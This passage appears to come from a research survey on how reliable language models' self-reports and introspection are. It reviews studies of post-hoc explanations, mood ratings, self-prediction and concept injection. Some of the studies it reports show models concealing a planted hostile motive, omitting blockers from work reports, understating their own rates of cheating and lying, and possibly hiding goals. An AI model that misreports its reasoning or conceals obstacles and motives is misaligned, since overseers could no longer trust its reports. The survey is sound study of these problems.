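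A practical test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the effect of such edits. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations the system had found. The larger model got better at recognising when a planted hint had changed its answer, from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one did not improve. The trained models' explanations of their ordinary behaviour helped weak outside models predict it but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method by Hase and Potts that raised scores by 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions, so a model can evidently learn to pass the planted-hint test without learning to explain itself more generally.

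### Explanations after the fact

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists that almost always included the same person, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then began the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that person out, along with a reason. In one version the reason was mild, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name. In the other, it was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards they asked the models why the person was missing.

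| Model | Left the item out, mild reason | Gave the planted reason | Left the item out, hostile reason | Gave the planted reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 35% | 74% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 71% | 92% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 14% | 92% | 1% |

The models often gave respectable reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields, instead of the planted one. The rates for the mild reasons are hard to interpret. The researchers asked the question after every answer, including those that still named the item, so DeepSeek-R1's rate could be as high as 63% among the answers that left it out. But a model that invented a sensible reason would sometimes match the planted one by chance. Neither problem matters much for the hostile reasons, which the models almost never repeated even though they acted on them.

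This doesn't prove that the models knew the real reason and hid it. Training discourages models from saying that they hate humans, so they would probably avoid that explanation whether or not they knew it was the cause. But this is a serious problem for anyone who interviews a model to find out whether it has bad motives, because the worst reasons were the least likely to come up.

A model can also misdescribe its reasoning on a task as harmless as addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One part of the computation estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to find its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding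 the tens.

The model had no obvious motive to lie about how it did the addition. Its training text is full of people explaining how to carry the 1, but contains no description of the method the model developed. The tracing relies on a simplified copy of parts of the model, so it may miss some of the computation, though the researchers checked important steps by changing activations in the original. This is also just one small example from an old model. Still, it shows that a model can give a right answer with a wrong explanation, and that a checker verifying only the arithmetic would not notice the wrong explanation.

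Some reports are wrong because they leave something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests the models often had the information and could report it when told to.

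Omissions are hard to catch from a report alone, as Park and colleagues found with written reasoning. When a model runs commands on a computer, however, the program can record every command and error message. A checker that reads this record can see that a file was missing without asking the model. The checker has no comparable record of why the model chose one word over another.

### Asking for a rating

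A model can also be asked to rate an internal state as a number. Some developers have models rate their own mood as part of welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether such ratings match probe measurements of the model's activations. They used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and generated 100 conversations with each. They trained a probe for each of four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, on the difference between responses the model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad.

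At every turn of a conversation, researchers asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, then removed the question before the conversation continued. They compared each rating with two probe readings, one from the model's last reply before the question and one from just before it gave its rating. If the ratings measured the model's state during the conversation, they should have matched the reading from that last reply.

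The ratings barely tracked the probe scores. Over ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores fell. Even where a rating had a clear positive relation to the first reading, that reading explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with almost 14% for the second reading.

Asking a model about its feelings shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so the effect has little to do with asking about feelings. The activations from the earlier reply stay the same, so a model could in principle use them, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that these models did.

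The ratings had some connection to the model's activations. When the researchers pushed the activations towards one end of a scale, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings weren't specific, since a rating was most closely related to the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32. A model's rating of its own mood also resembled its rating of the user's.

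The probes may measure the mood of the text rather than a mood of the model, and the second reading may partly capture the number the model was about to write. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. Among these models, the larger ones' ratings did not reflect the state before the question any better, but much larger models could behave differently. A developer using such ratings should at least compare them with a reading taken before the question, which most earlier studies did not do.

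### Reports that match a known cause

The best evidence that models can describe their own decisions comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, for example between apartments, according to randomly drawn weights. One model might give quiet a lot of weight and natural light very little. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When the researchers then asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers correlated at about 0.5 with the true weights. Training the models to report such weights accurately raised the correlation to about 0.75.

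The reports explained about a quarter of the variation in the weights before that training and a little over half afterwards (explained variation is the square of the correlation), so they could still be quite wrong. But because the weights were random, a model couldn't have got them right by repeating what people usually want in an apartment. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for human reports therefore does not apply here.

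In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit Plunkett and colleagues' study with strong controls against guessing from the input. They also note, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that the models may have reported stored knowledge about themselves rather than observed a decision as they made it. Fine-tuning a model to choose quiet apartments may also teach it that it likes quiet, just as people can know they are impatient without noticing their impatience at the time.

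The distinction matters much more when checking a single answer than when looking for a lasting habit, such as a preference that fine-tuning has put into the model. Stored knowledge of its preferences would not have enabled Claude 3.5 Haiku to report how it added 36 and 59, or Gemma to report that two variable names had misled it. To find out whether a report depends on the model's current state, researchers have to change that state, for example by inserting a known concept into the activations, and see whether the report changes to match.

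### Claims of feeling

Statements about feelings are even harder to check, because nobody can plant a feeling in a model and know that it is there. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Ethan Perez and Robert Long, 2023) proposes that developers train a model on questions about itself whose answers they can verify, test whether its accuracy carries over to new kinds of question, and only then ask about experiences. Consistency across contexts would add some support for the model's answers. The proposal depends on accuracy carrying over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, and the mixed results of Karvonen and colleagues show that it may not carry over far even among questions researchers can check.

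Sceptics doubt that a model's words are any evidence. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* discusses the "gaming problem", that a model trained on human writing can reproduce the signs of experience without having any experience. A chatbot may be playing a character, and Zakharova compares its reports to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of feeling although the character doesn't exist. Zakharova also argues that introspection requires a lasting subject and that current models lack one, so even a reliable report of an internal state would only be self-monitoring. Philosophers such as François Kammerer and Keith Frankish defend a looser definition, under which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way it can use to control its behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether the model feels anything has to settle this dispute, but a checker can use a report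 about uncertainty without doing so.

It may seem safer to believe a model that denies having feelings, since it isn't claiming anything remarkable. But a denial has the same weakness. How much any statement should change someone's mind depends on how likely the model was to make it in each case:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if it has feelings) / P(statement if it does not)

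Suppose a company trains a model to deny having feelings, and the model does so in 99% of conversations. If the training would have worked equally well on a model with feelings, that model would also deny them 99% of the time, so the denial isn't evidence either way. The same reasoning applies to a model that has learned to claim feelings, whether from its developer or from the human writing it was trained on. Getting a model to drop its usual denial doesn't help either, because it may then just repeat what people tend to write about themselves.

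The same goes for a model that says it has no hidden goal. An honest model with no such goal and a model that had learned to keep its goal secret would both say this.

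## Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

If a second model can predict the main model's behaviour as well as the main model can, an operator gains nothing by asking the main model about itself, and has less reason to suspect the second model of hiding something. If the main model predicts itself better, a separate checker misses some of the information the main model has about itself. Researchers test for this advantage, called privileged access, by comparing the two models' predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, treats privileged access as a hypothesis and cites evidence on both sides.

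### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

Most later work responds to an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models hypothetical questions about their own short answers. For example, a model might see the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and have to predict the second character of the answer it would give if asked for the next country. If it would answer Togo, the right prediction is "o". The questions were about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and simply give it. The models could not write out any reasoning first.

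The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers recorded how a model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, answered many ordinary questions.
2. They fine-tuned it on 30,000 hypothetical questions, with correct answers taken from that record. They call the result M1.
3. This training slightly changed the model's behaviour, so they trained a different model, M2, on M1's new answers. M2 got the same number and mix of examples as M1.
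4. They tested how well M1 and M2 predicted M1's behaviour on kinds of question that neither had met in training.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

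The trained models also seemed able to estimate how likely their other possible answers were, although the training examples had included only the most likely one. When Llama predicted the second letter of an animal name, training on its own behaviour cut the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. Llama's improvement was smaller for other properties.

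The researchers then took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it to change that behaviour. The training data was 1,000 ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions, and it also changed the model's answers to other prompts. Where an answer had changed, the model's prediction matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself in the earlier training would have kept predicting its old answers.

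The ability was narrow. The models struggled to predict the third word of an answer or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They couldn't tell whether a user's opinion would bias them. They also didn't improve consistently on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suspect that M1 succeeds through *self-simulation*. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", M1 may first compute "Fuji" and then, in later layers, pick out the "u". If so, M1 works out its answer and reports on that, without consulting any stored description of itself. A person does much the same when asked "What would you say if I asked you the capital of France?" and thinks about France.

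Self-simulation would explain why the predictions followed the changed behaviour, since the same altered weights produce both the answer and the prediction. It would also explain the trouble with predicting stories, because a model can hardly work out a whole story internally before writing the first word. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access, but they do not accept that it would be introspection in their stronger sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as such.

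Even when simulation works, it has limited value for checking, because anyone who can ask M1 the hypothetical question can also ask it the real one. Asking the real question takes about the same effort, and at a temperature of zero it shows what M1 does, while the prediction is wrong half the time. Predictions would be more valuable for tasks that are slow or dangerous to run, such as a long job on a company's live systems, but such tasks are far beyond anything the method has handled.

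### A near-twin as the outsider

GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, so M1 may have predicted its own behavior better because similar models behave alike and M1 is most similar to itself. Another model nearly identical to M1 might have predicted it just as well.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in a test of 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins, such as versions of the model OLMo whose training had merely started from different random numbers. The researchers chose grammar because they could measure a model's knowledge of it without asking the model anything. Given a pair of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", they computed

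direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model can introspect, its judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin, a differently fine-tuned version or another member of its family. The match with unrelated models was only about 0.03 lower. After adjustment for how similar two models' probabilities were, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected.

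In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models which of two words better continued a text. The result was the same, even for random strings of words, which had no right answer that all the models could have learned. The models did well on the grammar questions, so they evidently understood what the researchers were asking.

This is good evidence that the models didn't use their own probabilities when they judged sentences. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because the models in the grammar study hadn't been trained to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training. A more decisive test would be to train a model nearly identical to M1 on M1's behaviour and see whether M1 still predicted itself better.

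In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey offers a way to reconcile the two studies. In Lindsey's view, models predict themselves better than other models do because they have access to their own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. An operator mainly needs to know which other models share the advantage. If the advantage comes from similarity, a closely related checker would share more of it than an unrelated one. But a closely related checker is also more likely to accept the main model's mistakes.

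### Two definitions and a thermometer

Researchers also disagree about whether a model must know itself better than an outsider does for its self-reports to count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a self-report only has to be accurate and caused by the state it describes.

Comșa and Shanahan apply this to two examples. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no way to do that, and they conclude that it was imitating human writers. They accept the second example, which involves the sampling temperature. A model has no direct access to this setting, because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores. It can't have learned the setting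 in training either, since the user or operator chooses it for each request.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. At 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature causally influenced the answer through the sentence. The researchers gave these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

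Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Their stricter definition therefore requires a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model would qualify if it could easily report a state that outsiders could find only with a probe that needs a lot of computation.

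A repeat of the temperature test used four models from OpenAI and Google at settings from 0 to 2, with prompts for factual sentences, "crazy" ones or neither. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models also judged sentences by the other models. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they did no better on their own sentences than other models did.

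The temperature case therefore fails the strict definition, and most of these reports would fail the light one as well. A model that answers "high" after every crazy sentence will be right whenever the temperature is high, but the request for a crazy sentence caused its answer. Comșa and Shanahan's examples may still meet the light definition, since their prompt didn't ask for either style. But a few correct answers can't establish a causal link without a test that varies only the temperature.

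A model could in principle detect a high temperature in its own text better than an unrelated model could. At a high temperature, the software picks more words that the model gave a low probability. The model could find these words by comparing the text with its own probabilities, while an unrelated model would have only its own, different probabilities to use. The models in this test apparently did not make this comparison.

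The strict definition is more useful for choosing between a self-report and a separate checker, because it tests whether the self-report has an advantage. But whether a self-report meets the definition depends on what the third party can do. If the third party may run the main model, M1, it can find out what M1 would answer by asking it. On a literal reading, M1's self-predictions would then fail the strict definition, although Song, Lederman and colleagues cite them as evidence of privileged access.

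### Looking for an advantage without special training

Naphade and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own behavior better than other models can, without being trained to do so. They used four tasks and did not allow written reasoning during the predictions. In the first, a model had to predict a particular word near the start of its own answer. In the second, it had to predict how it would judge an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length. In the third, it had to identify which of several similar questions had produced one of its answers. In the fourth, it had to write clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word.

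Models generally did better at these tasks with their own behaviour than other models did with that same behaviour. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the evidence is modest. The comparison did not adjust for how similar the models were, so a very similar model might have done just as well. The clue task may only require two copies of a model to associate words in the same way, which they would do without self-knowledge.

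On the dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came closer to its eventual conclusion when it predicted what it would conclude after reasoning than when it answered immediately. The researchers looked for an explanation in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. Asking it for a prediction made it spread its attention more evenly over the text, which accounted for about 24% of the change in its leaning between the two options. The researchers suggest that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the request may have made the model think harder about the dilemma rather than examine itself.

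### Everyday behaviour and misbehaviour

Several other comparisons found no advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained one version of each model on records of its own behaviour and another on records of the other model's behaviour. The versions trained on the other model's behaviour did as well as those trained on their own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also compared Llama and Qwen, and found that a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct.

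Some evidence suggests that models do know themselves better than other models do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations by models from different families did, even stronger ones. Some models may have benefited from reasoning that the outside models hadn't seen, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models that explain a target model from its activations also usually do better if they start out as copies of it.

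In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of using a model's own activations to predict its correctness depended on the subject of the question. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question. The two kinds of probe did about equally well overall. But the models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80% of the questions, so a sign that one knew the answer usually applied to the other as well.

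On questions that only one of the two models got right, the probes that read the target's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This makes sense if each model has learned a somewhat different set of facts. But the 5% figure may be too high. On these questions the target is wrong whenever the outside model is right, so a probe that detects whether the outside model knows the answer will make wrong predictions about the target.

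*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest comparison on predicting misbehaviour. It used nine evaluations of behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback, cheating on a task or lying under pressure. The twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would behave this way in different situations, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated its predictions with what it did. They also asked the models about "capable AI agents in general".

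| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Comparing the self-reports with the 0.35 puts them at a slight disadvantage, because averaging several answers removes some of the noise. A better test compares how well each model's answers fit its own behaviour with how well they fit other models' behaviour. The answers fit the model's own behaviour better by only 0.02. Similarity between the models doesn't explain this small gap, since in some evaluations differences between models made up nearly all of the variation that the researchers could measure reliably.

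The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than the rates for AI agents in general. When given a record of a model's past behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made predictions that correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.28, compared with 0.19 when the models used the record to predict their own behaviour. The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. An operator who wants to know when a model is likely to misbehave would therefore do better to look at measurements of similar models than to ask the model itself.

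### Reports and decisions with a shared cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the model for a link between its behaviour and its reports. They extended earlier work by Plunkett and colleagues on models with randomly drawn preferences. They used an adapter to train Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five features, such as price and noise. The training examples contained only choices, and the researchers asked the model about the weights in separate conversations.

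The model learned to apply the intended weights before it could accurately report the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. In two of them, the reported weights had a negative correlation with the actual weights.

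The researchers switched off parts of the adapter and found that the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the time the reports became accurate. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can use this information only if it is available early enough. A test on a 14-billion-parameter model supports this. Its reports were much more accurate when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

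They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one. For every adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to making choices and to reporting weights, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. To check this by experiment, they switched off all but the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other task. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

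This is better evidence of a causal link than correct answers alone, and the method works without anyone reading the reports. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score is weak evidence of whether a particular model's reports are accurate. The method has been tried only on simple preferences in adapters.

The study didn't test whether a model can report its own weights better than an outsider can infer them, and an outsider would probably do well here. The researchers worked out the weights behind a model's behaviour from just 16 of its choices. However, they already knew which five features mattered and that the model was adding them up, which an operator usually wouldn't know. If a model rarely acts on a preference, an outsider may not have enough choices to learn from, and a self-report shown to be linked to the preference would be much more useful.

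## Experiments that test whether a report depends on an internal state

Comparing a model with an outside observer can show which better predicts the model's behavior, but not whether the model's report would have changed if its internal state had been different. To test this, researchers have to change the state without changing the text, then ask the model to report on its state. The usual method is *concept injection*, which Jack Lindsey introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

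### Adding a concept to a running model

Many concepts roughly correspond to a pattern in the activations at one layer. If someone adds the pattern for bread while the model is running, the model becomes more likely to write about bread. Lindsey's test used this in four steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a vector *v* for bread.
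2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. While the model reads the question and answers it, add the vector to its activations *h* at one layer, so that they become *h* + α*v*. The number α is the strength of the injection.
4. Run the same prompt without an injection and compare the answers.

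The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't tell from the prompt whether one has taken place. The researcher knows, and can mark the model's report as right or wrong.

Lindsey tried 50 words on nine Claude models. A run counted as a success only if the model coherently reported noticing something before it wrote the concept's name, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong. This happened in one reply, where the model denied any injection until the word appeared in the middle of the denial.

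Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the newest models in the test, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 runs without one. In one example, Opus 4.1 received a vector for text in capital letters and reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. More often it missed the injection. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the injection plainly affected its answer. When it received the vector for "ocean", for example, it added that the ocean remained calm. With very strong injections, it wrote about the concept instead of answering the question, or produced garbled text.

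These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose a model notices one injection in five, never raises a false alarm, and receives an injection in half of its runs. A "yes" then means there was certainly an injection, while a "no" only lowers the chance of one from 50% to 44%. A "yes" is less conclusive when injections are rare, because zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, if only one run in a hundred contained an injection, about fifteen in every sixteen alarms would be false.

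### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey uses four criteria to decide whether a model's description of its state shows introspective awareness:

1. **Accuracy.** The description has to be true.
2. **Grounding.** It has to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developer trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded.
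3. **Internality.** The influence has to run inside the model and not through its own text. A model that notices it has been writing strange replies, and concludes that someone has tampered with it, fails this test.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model has to register the fact about its state internally before or while it reports it. Suppose an injection makes a model likely to say "love", and someone asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word has become likely. The report is true and the state caused it, but the model recognised nothing.

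Concept injection tests the first two criteria directly, and requiring the model to report the injection before naming the concept addresses the third. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the fourth. The vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to the sentence "Yes, I detect an injected thought." Lindsey argues that to produce this sentence, the model must in some way have represented that something unusual was happening, but doesn't claim to have found that representation.

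Most later studies pay more attention to whether a model notices an injection than to whether it names the injected concept, because an injection can produce the right name without the model using any self-knowledge. Morris and Plunkett pointed this out in 2025 and called it causal bypassing.

### A general push towards "yes"

A simpler explanation is that injections make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the injections produced no extra "yes" answers. But a count of answers can miss a real push. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) therefore looked at the raw scores behind the answers:

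Δ*L* = score of "yes" − score of "no"

In Llama-3.1-8B, this gap was −3.96 without an injection, which gives "yes" a probability of about 2% if those are the only two answers. If an injection added 5 to the gap on every question, the probability of "yes" to the question about injected thoughts would rise to 74%. On a factual question where the gap was −12, it would rise to only about 0.1%, and an experimenter who counts answers would see no change.

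The study found a push of this kind. A strong injection into the model's earliest layer shifted its scores on all yes/no questions, and this shift fully explained its apparent 97.3% accuracy at detecting injections. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that repeated Lindsey's experiment on 14 open models, links the size of such shifts to how confident the model already was in its "yes" or "no". It recommends comparing score gaps rather than answers.

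The objection is weaker for large models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. On simple questions whose correct answer was no, injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no". Neither model claimed to detect an injection in runs without one, but there were only 30 such runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

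They also tried questions that resembled the one about injected thoughts but whose correct answer was clearly "no". At one setting that worked well for the real question, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. When the researchers asked whether *another* model had received an injection, Qwen said yes at many layers as often as it did about itself, so its answers at those layers are not evidence that it detected its own injection. At other layers, it said yes clearly more often to the question about itself than to any control question. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the effect is real, which seems fair, but anyone who relied on a single "yes" from such a model would often be misled.

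### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's highest rates were 32% and 13%. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognised the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

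Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content. On this view, the right names come from the injection itself, which gradually pushes the model towards talking about the concept. Three further experiments fit this:

- The researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the name of the concept. This raised Qwen's rate of correct names by up to 18 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.
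- They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but with injections in the later half of its layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They counted how many words Qwen wrote before it named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Right ones came after about 15 with an early injection and 43 with a somewhat later one.

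Lindsey found a similar pattern. When he injected the negative of a concept's vector, Opus 4.1 noticed about as often as it did with the original vector, but it named things with no discernible connection to the concept, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". A version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests did report injections when there were none, most often naming "apple" and "elephant".

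A model of this kind can report that its processing is unusual and then give a confabulated account of how. The report gives an operator reason to investigate, but the model's explanation is not a reliable place to start. Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's view of human self-knowledge, but still count detecting the unusual processing as introspection.

### Denials that hide a signal

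Models may detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version of the test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, which they had written in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. Any trace had to come from the stored activations for the earlier text, so the model couldn't be reacting to an ongoing disturbance.

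The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of waiting for the model to say it. When they asked plainly whether the model detected an injected thought, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone who read only the answers would see a denial nearly every time and learn almost nothing about whether a thought had been injected.

The activations were more informative. Using the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into word probabilities, the researchers saw the probability of "yes" start to rise around layer 48 of 64. In runs with an injection, it came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in much larger models. Even when those models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to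 1,000 times higher than in untouched runs.

The researchers added to the prompt a passage arguing that models can introspect. It explained how information from earlier text reaches later layers and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this passage, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% after an injection but only from 0.2% to 0.8% without one, making "yes" about 50 times as likely with an injection as without.

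Other results don't support the conclusion that the model needed accurate information about itself. The text helped about as much when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. The researchers also asked a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Balanced accuracy was 68% with no extra text and 84% with meaningless filler, the best result for this model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the text about introspection lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The group's blog post, *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, also notes that poetic prompts about resonance and echoes produced similar shifts.

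The controls also leave some doubt. Injections barely changed the answers to obvious factual questions, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points. In some conditions, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answers to questions about injections.

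The activations also carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers asked the model to choose from a numbered list of nine concepts and read the probability it gave each number. In the best condition, this method recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits. It nearly always identified programming and usually death and truth, but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the injection left a trace, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that it doesn't show the model recognised the trace. The concept was also easiest to recover under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance.

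For an operator with access to the activations, the trace may be useful whether or not the model recognises it. The model can flatly deny an injection while its internal signal for "yes" is strong, so a denial is a poor reason to stop looking. But the operator needs to compare that signal with runs that use the same prompt and no injection, because the wording alone can change the baseline a great deal. After one poetic text, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% without an injection, and an injection lowered it.

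### How a disturbance becomes a report

Two studies in 2026 looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, worked mainly with Gemma3-27B and injected 500 concepts. It describes a two-stage process. In the layers just after the injection, very many features, called *evidence carriers*, each respond weakly to certain kinds of disturbance. In later layers, a smaller set of *gates* promotes the answer "no" by default. When enough evidence carriers respond, they suppress the gates, and the model can say "yes".

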